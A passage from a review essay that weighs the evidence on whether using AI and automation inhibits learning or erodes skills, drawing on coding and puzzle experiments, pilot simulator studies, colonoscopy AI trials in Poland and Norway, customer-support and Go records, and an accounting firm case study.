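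The participants had no skill with Trio to lose, so this is good evidence of upskilling inhibition, at least after half an hour's work. Debugging is also the skill an engineer needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. An engineer who learned a library this way could be more vulnerable to commission errors when using it later, though Shen and Tamkin didn't test for that.

They watched screen recordings of 25 engineers in the AI group and described six ways of using the assistant. The average scores varied widely:

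| How the engineers used AI | Number | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
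| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The slowest group learned the least, so spending more time on the task was not enough to produce learning.

Newer coding agents, which edit the program directly, leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a simple web game. Some used an agent, while the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices using the agent produced code as accurate as more skilled students did, so a teacher looking only at the finished game couldn't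 have told the two groups apart.

All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but they started from better code. Among students whose first versions had been equally accurate, the former agent users did worse. This comparison is open to doubt, because students who reached the same accuracy without an agent were probably stronger programmers. The experiment tested how well students knew one program rather than how well they could program in general.

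### Who asks for help

The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in the study's table may partly reflect differences that already existed between the engineers. Suppose half of a class would score 80 on a test and half would score 60, and AI help has no effect on either group. If three-quarters of the weaker students ask for help but only a quarter of the stronger ones do, those who ask will average 65 and those who don't will average 75, so the help will appear to have lowered scores by ten points.

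The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* offers a way around this problem. Besides comparing people who asked for help with people who didn't, Shang Wu and colleagues randomly varied how much the help cost. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, earning a point for each puzzle they solved. One group had no AI. The other two could buy hints that each revealed one object's position, for 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The group offered cheaper hints took an average of 6.7, and the other took 3.3.

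Between the first and last unaided tests, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive hints by 1.66, and the group with cheap hints by 1.32. We would expect this order if hints displaced learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-hint groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. All three groups were about equally accurate in the final test, but the cheap-hint group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-AI group, a significant difference. The randomised comparison therefore gives some evidence that easy access to help slowed people's later work, but no evidence that it made them less accurate.

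Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint. The number of hints they took did not predict their improvement. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that engineers learned well if they kept thinking while they used AI. But in both experiments people chose how hard to think, and those who thought harder may have been more motivated anyway.

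### Giving up sooner

The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* measured effort more directly. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. The aided groups had an assistant based on GPT-5 but lost access to it without warning before the last three questions. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

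| Trial | Solved by controls | Solved by former AI users | Skipped by controls | Skipped by former AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. They removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second trial based exclusions on a short test given beforehand, and similar shares of each group dropped out. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

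Skipping appears to explain only part of the lower scores. In the second trial, former AI users answered 90% of the questions and got about 79% of those right. If they had answered 93%, as the controls did, and been as accurate on the extra questions, they would have solved about 73% instead of 71%. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly 2 of the 6 points in that trial and, by the same calculation, about 6 of the 13 points in the reading trial.

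The remainder may come from low effort rather than a lack of skill. People can also save effort by typing a careless answer, and these participants had no financial reason to try hard. Paying for correct answers on the final questions would help to show how much of the gap came from effort, because if former AI users caught up when they were paid, they must already have had the skill.

In the second trial, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who had not used it. The three groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, so self-selection is less of a worry than in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But the final test had only three easy fraction problems, which makes it a weak measure of people's skill and an even weaker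 measure of their patience.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel harder and asking for help becomes more tempting. That would produce something like Carr's degeneration effect by reducing motivation rather than skill. The trials could not test whether people would then go back to the assistant, because it was unavailable for the last questions.

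### When aided practice improves unaided work

Other students have done better alone after using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use generative AI in half of the laboratory sessions, and about two-thirds of those allowed to use it used the ChatGPT account provided. Everyone then took a test without help.

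On the first test, students without access to AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access raised the score by 6.7 percentage points. On a different test about a week later, taken without AI, the students who had been allowed AI earlier scored 5.1 points higher than the others. The essays they wrote that day without AI were also better in style and more relevant to the question. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of their advantage.

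The students in the Turkish classrooms could have the chatbot solve the kind of problems they later faced on the exam. The American students could have AI draft their essays, but the tests measured their knowledge of the topic. Access to AI reduced the time they spent writing by 12% and increased the time they spent reading and searching for information by 10%. An aid that takes over one part of a task may leave more time to learn another. This doesn't explain why the later essays improved, though, since AI had done some of the earlier writing.

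Here too, the results varied with how people used the aid. About half of the AI users mainly asked for explanations, and their gains on the tests lasted. About a third mainly had the AI produce text, and their first essays were better, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI. Customer-support agents seemed to keep some of their gains during outages of an AI assistant. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests a similar reason: the agents could revise the assistant's suggestions and see how customers reacted.

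Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which would be about 4.5 percentage points on their own test. Bastani's open chatbot produced a loss of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of the gains came from systems designed to coach students, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot as they please. It does show that learning with AI doesn't always leave people less able to work alone.

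### Whether anyone lost a skill

None of these experiments shows that people lost a skill they already had. Most were designed to study learning, and those that tested people beforehand gave them little time to fall out of practice.

| Experiment | Time with the aid | When the unaided test took place | Tested the skill beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nimwegen and colleagues | Nine puzzles | Eight months later | No |
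| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Same session | No, but adjusted for earlier grades |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Same session | No, the library was new to everyone |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | Same session | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a 15-minute session | Same session | In the last two trials |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Same session and a week later | Yes |

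Liu's second trial comes closest. People who had used AI mainly for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on their first test, while the controls' scores held steady. Less effort, or the abrupt loss of help they had started to count on, is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. In the logic-puzzle experiment, where everyone was new to the task, almost all the participants improved.

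When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, less experienced programmers there worked faster and wrote better code, according to a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub by Kreitmeir and Raschky, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). This suggests that those programmers had not become helpless without ChatGPT. But comparing their work before and after the ban mainly shows what the tool had been contributing, not whether they had become better or worse programmers since they started using it.

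The short experiments could underestimate the long-term effect if small losses accumulate over years of daily use, or overestimate it if people learn when to work alone. Testing people immediately adds to the uncertainty, since the gap between van Nimwegen's groups became clear only after eight months, while the benefit that Contractor and Reyes measured shrank by about a quarter in a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do alone.

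A direct test of deskilling would require randomly assigning experienced professionals to work for months with or without an aid. In a hospital or an airline, that could mean deliberately letting some staff get out of practice. Researchers have instead studied workplaces that were introducing an aid anyway, as in the colonoscopy studies, and compared professionals' unaided work before and after its introduction.

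## Performance records of working professionals

Airline pilots hand much of their work to automation but must still be able to fly without it, and researchers can test this ability safely in a simulator. But most of these tests compare pilots with one another or with a fixed standard, not with their own earlier performance, so they are indirect evidence of deskilling.

### Hand-flying and navigation

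In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the plane's position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in working pilots who had automation to do these tasks.

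Researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines, with an average of 17,844 hours' flying experience. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. Yet when flying this way while arriving at the airport, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions and more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48. With full automation, the figures were 1 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

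The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 reached the beacon, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

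Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed something wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude, including seven of the 11 who had checked another altimeter. When all the airspeed readings failed, as they did on flight 447, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others.

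Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots who use automation for a long time retain their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is plausible because it matches the 1971 result, but the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The pilots reported thorough training, so they probably once navigated better, but how much better is unknown.

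About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. But mind-wandering during the test could also cause mistakes in pilots whose skills are intact.

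### Recent practice and precise flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. This avoided a common problem with volunteers, who may be unusually confident of their flying. Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a simulator without an autopilot or flight director, and the researchers measured how far the plane strayed from the radio beams that mark the ideal path to the runway. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and give these averages for the four groups:

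| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24 |

The long-haul pilots flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. The type of route a pilot flew predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school did.

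Comparing the four groups helps to separate the effects of lack of practice and age. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier report from the project by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, covered only short-haul first officers and long-haul captains. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the deviation that a licence test allows, compared with two of the 30 first officers, and the captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large. But the captains were also 20 years older, and their latest simulator training had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. In the full study, the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, so age alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the fleets.

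The type of plane remains a possible explanation. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340, which is more than four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the planes could have affected the results.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to automation. Pilots in both fleets use it heavily, and long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long. The study is good evidence for Carr's claim that unused skills decay, but weaker evidence that automation caused these pilots' lack of practice.

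Some of the gap may reflect how pilots chose to fly. In the 2018 reanalysis, short-haul pilots more often kept correcting their height, while long-haul pilots were more likely to hold a steady course slightly off the ideal path, which takes less effort. But the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so a pilot who could easily have flown closer to the path had a reason to do so.

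These results are compatible with Casner's, because a long-haul pilot can fly less precisely than a short-haul colleague and still stay within 300 feet of the right altitude. Whether the skill counts as "intact" depends on how much precision the situation requires.

Other tests of manual flying have produced less reassuring results. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reports that 30 airline pilots flying without automation performed five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. They must have met that standard to qualify, so the result suggests that their skills had declined. According to Haslbeck and Kirchner, Gillen's pilots also rated their skills more highly than their performance justified. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes flight data from one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder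 movements after the autopilot disconnected during an approach. Without older data, nobody can tell whether that share has risen.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

Researchers can follow the same professionals over time in colonoscopy because hospitals already record how often doctors find abnormalities. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

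Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible polyps on the screen. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The researchers counted only the 1,443 procedures in which the software was off:

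| | Three months before AI | Three months after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients found to have cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

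The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from a comparison that was not randomised. Once a centre had the software, a random schedule determined on which days it was switched on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on AI days and 22.4% on the others, which shows how much the software helped during those months. The 28.4% figure comes from the months before the software arrived, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so no centre without it could show what would have happened anyway.

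### What else changed

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had less urgent reasons for the procedure and fewer adenomas.

The patients also differed in ways the researchers could measure. In the unaided procedures, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would tend to raise it because men have more adenomas. Adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. But the adjustment treated age only as under 60 or not, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

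Zhou (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, that some differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas even if they were as skilled as before.

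The detection rate on AI days is another reason for doubt. It was lower than the rate before the software arrived, though not significantly (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on days with and without AI, as it did. Deskilling could produce a similar pattern, because the software can mark only what the doctor brings into view, but one would expect the software to make up for at least some of the lost vigilance.

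The fall also varied widely between centres. The rates after AI in this table follow from the paper's counts:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it does not explain the overall fall well, because centres with unusually low rates should have improved. The result might not recur with another group, because five female endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2%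 to 22.4%.

### The outcomes that did not fall significantly

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism that genuine skill loss should also have lowered the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, neither of which fell significantly. This criticism is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by about 20% (p = 0.071), nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of adenomas varies widely from patient to patient, so a real fall is harder to detect.

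The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

A more serious difficulty is how quickly the effect appeared. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for other reasons, because such experienced endoscopists would not change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise adenomas. The researchers themselves propose that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. This is closer to the loss of persistence in Liu's fraction experiments than to a loss of skill. The consequence is the same for a patient examined on a day without AI, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating should recover much faster than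 one who has lost an ability.

### No lasting change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

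Norway's national registry records how often doctors find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so Pedersen and colleagues used that measure instead of the adenoma detection rate. They analysed the six doctors who had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies separately from the seven who had performed between 100 and 1,000.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
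|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from start to end for three and rose for three.

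The less experienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Those in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found polyps less often. The doctors had gained an average of 17 months' experience between the first and last phases without clearly improving. That could be upskilling inhibition, but they may already have reached a plateau. Pedersen and colleagues cite another Norwegian study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed similar trainees who never used AI. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the estimate less certain.

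The experienced doctors may never have come to rely on the software, in which case their steady performance doesn't show what happens to doctors who do. They did not find more polyps when the AI was on, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing.

### How far the two studies disagree

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
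| Measure | At least one adenoma, confirmed in the laboratory | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with the size estimated by eye |
| Software | ENDO-AID | GI Genius |
| Time studied | About six months | Up to three and a half years |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | After the AI had gone |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

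The Polish and Norwegian results do not necessarily conflict, even though only the Polish one is statistically significant. Both confidence intervals include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89, which correspond to a fall of about two to five percentage points from a detection rate of 28.4%. An approximate test of the difference between the results gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

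The choice of measure could also hide a real effect. The Norwegian registry does not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook. If doctors became less vigilant but missed only these polyps, the decline would appear in the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one. The Norwegian measure does include serrated polyps, which are flatter and can also lead to cancer, while the Polish detection rate left them out.

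Pedersen and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance may have faded once the software was gone. If so, the Norwegian result offers little reassurance to a hospital that keeps its AI, because its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones when the software breaks down for a day.

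Judging by the Norwegian data, the patients' ages alone do not explain the fall in Poland. In Norway, the odds of finding a polyp rose by about 17% with each additional five years of age. At that rate, if the Polish patients in the later period had been three years younger than those in the earlier one, the odds would have fallen by about 9%, far less than the 31% that Budzyń and colleagues found. The waiting-list patients may, however, have differed in other ways.

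Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study that found no decline either, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after AI was introduced. Detection without AI held steady overall. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster than before, while those with low rates saw no significant change. Over three years, however, doctors could have improved for many other reasons.

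Sánchez classifies the Polish finding as a signal, meaning it justifies further research but does not establish an effect. That seems right. The study gives hospitals a reason to check unaided detection, but its estimate of a six-point fall is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

### Replies to the Polish study

The journal published three letters in response, along with a reply from the researchers. In one letter, van de Sande and colleagues, who prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling", suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist who can count on the software to spot polyps may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel, telling harmless growths from dangerous ones and deciding what to do next.

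If that happened in Poland, some other part of the doctors' work should have improved. The study found no sign of this. The number of advanced adenomas did not rise, and the share of incomplete examinations went from 0.5% to 1.2%, though that was only 12 patients in all. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel or classified growths, so they could easily have missed an improvement. But van de Sande and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the study shows reallocation is already happening.

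Even if doctors redirect their attention usefully, patients examined without AI still need someone to watch for polyps. The new name is more neutral about whether the doctor is worse overall, but it does not explain the lower detection rate.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment as evidence that endoscopists who use AI look for its markings instead of searching for polyps. For *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 colonoscopy videos to 21 people with varying experience, once with AI markings and once without. With the markings, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. The markings didn't help viewers detect polyps faster, although the software itself was faster than they were.

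One would expect automation complacency to reduce eye movement, but less eye movement is not always harmful, since a marking can direct the eyes straight to a polyp and make some searching unnecessary. The experiment also didn't test whether months of using AI change how people search without it.

Levartovsky and Kopylov also warned that AI may do little to improve the detection of serrated polyps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that skill loss could be greater for these polyps, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials that control for changes over time. They also cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of pilots as an example of the damage automation does, although that study compared long-haul with short-haul pilots rather than different levels of automation.

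### Whether trials exaggerate the benefit of AI

Budzyń and colleagues also concluded that randomised trials may overstate how much AI helps in colonoscopy. In most of these trials, the control group consists of colonoscopies performed without AI. If the doctors who perform them use AI at other times and have become less vigilant without it, the control group will do worse than ordinary practice did before AI arrived.

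Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients, and doctors using it find them in 30%. The real gain is 2 percentage points. But if the AI users' unaided rate has meanwhile fallen to 24%, a trial that compares their aided and unaided work will show a gain of 6 points.

The Polish figures fit this account. On the random schedule, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had AI. The account would also help to explain why a review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found higher detection with AI (44.7%) than without it (36.7%), while many observational studies of ordinary practice found no benefit. Zhou's own hospital tried AI for three months and found no significant difference in detection (40.1% with AI, 41.8% without).

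But each part of this evidence has another explanation. The Polish doctors may have seen different patients in the two periods, and doctors in a trial may use AI more carefully than doctors in a busy clinic. Zhou adds that the hypothesis is hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI. If they had not, AI can't have deskilled them. Researchers could also check whether unaided detection declined during each trial.

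### Support agents and Go players

Some professionals have done better unaided after working or studying with AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. During text chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most.

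Occasional outages of the assistant let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During the outages, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, they should have fallen back to their old speed. The lasting gain was greater among agents who had followed the suggestions more closely, the opposite of what one would expect if following an aid always prevented learning.

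Agents could not choose when an outage happened, so self-selection is less of a problem than in experiments where people decide when to ask for help. But they chose how closely to follow the assistant, and the keener learners may have followed it more. Some agents would also have become faster through experience alone. Most of the benefit went to newer agents, so the outages are better evidence of how people learn a job than of whether experts keep their skills.

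In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and strong programs soon became available for study. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after programs surpassed people. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

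Players can't consult a program during a professional game, so the records of these games show unaided performance over a long period. Part of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings, and a program may favour moves like its own. Even so, the records show that experts can learn from an aid that is far better than they are.

Go players practise under conditions that few workplaces offer. They make every decision in a game themselves before reviewing it with a program, and a player who stopped thinking would soon lose to one who hadn't. The Polish endoscopists, by contrast, saw the software's markings while they were still searching, and they got no feedback when an adenoma went unnoticed.

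## Workplace case studies and surveys

Performance records can show that unaided work got worse without showing how. The colonoscopy researchers could only guess at what the Polish doctors had started doing differently. Case studies can help explain such declines, because researchers can ask people what they did over several years and what their managers expected of them. Surveys reach more people but usually collect much less detail from each.

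### Seven years with an accounting program

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does the accounts of other companies, which includes recording how their buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. The country's accounting and tax rules treat this depreciation differently, so accountants must track the gap between the two figures. If a company writes off €10,000 a year on a machine in its accounts but €25,000 a year for tax, the totals are €45,000 apart after three years, and an accountant who has ignored the gap will struggle to trace where it came from.

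In 2008, the firm bought a program that handled all of this. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and filled in a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It incorporated changes in the law and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The reports had often contained errors, but now the tax office rarely had to contact the firm.

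The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, and the firm took some steps to keep them informed. It appointed one of them as "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on the lessons to the others. The program could also display the reasoning behind its calculations. Little of this worked as intended:

| Part of the job | What the accountants did once they trusted the program |
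|---|---|
| Following the calculations | They rarely opened the display that explained them |
| Keeping up with tax law | One recalled tuning out during internal training, and outside courses were optional |
| Checking the reports | They sent them to the tax office without further examination |

One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, said she had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the program. Her colleague Sue said there was no danger "because [it] worked". The program rarely failed, and the accountants made almost no commission errors despite neglecting their checks for years. A test that let them use the program would therefore have found little wrong.

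Managers removed the program in 2015, although it had never broken down, because they wanted the whole firm on one system and didn't realise how much the accountants depended on it. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't add up. Nobody had been recording the gap between the two depreciation figures. Amy said "we kind of didn't even know" that the program did this. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports, and one accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

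### Who had lost a skill

The errors alone don't establish deskilling, because errors were also frequent before 2008. A return to manual work might bring back the old error rate even if nobody has forgotten anything. But that doesn't explain as easily why the accountants didn't know a basic step.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count inhibited learning as a form of skill erosion, and their case seems to include both inhibited learning and the loss of existing skills. Amy joined the firm at about the time the program arrived. She knew how to handle ordinary depreciation but had never mastered the harder cases, so her difficulties look more like upskilling inhibition. Sue had been there since about 2001 and had plenty of experience with fixed assets, so she was describing deskilling when she said she now felt uncertain how to do the task. John, the team leader, also had experience from before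 the program and said that "the skills had eroded". Some knowledge must also have gone out of date, since the tax rules change every year.

The evidence that anyone lost a skill depends heavily on what a few people remembered. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm, but the first took place in November 2016, after the program was gone. For comparison, they had no earlier test scores and no similar firm that had kept working by hand. They did challenge inconsistencies in what people told them, and the faulty balance sheets are evidence that doesn't depend on memory.

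### The cycle

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A tired person can drink coffee or sleep better. Coffee works at once, but it makes the lack of sleep easier to ignore. An accountant with a difficult task can similarly master it, which takes time, or hand it to software. The second choice can start a cycle:

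1. The software makes the task easy, so the accountant relies on it.
2. Nothing goes wrong, and the accountant assumes that nothing needs attention.
3. The accountant stops following the calculations, keeping up with the rules and checking the results.
4. Knowledge of the task fades or never develops.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand, so the accountant needs the software more.

The firm went through a parallel cycle. The software saved time and managers saw no ill effects, so they had no business reason to insist on training. They encouraged the accountants to take courses but never tested their knowledge. This made it easier for each accountant to stop learning, which didn't hurt the firm's results as long as the software was running.

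The individual cycle closely resembles Carr's degeneration effect, and the case offers some evidence that lost skill in turn increases reliance, a step that his puzzle experiment and audit study didn't test. After the removal, the accountants pleaded with managers to build the missing function into the new system. But skilled accountants would also have wanted it back, because it saved so much work. The researchers showed their model to practising accountants, who found it understandable and relevant. That suggests the pattern is familiar in the profession, though it doesn't test whether each step causes the next.

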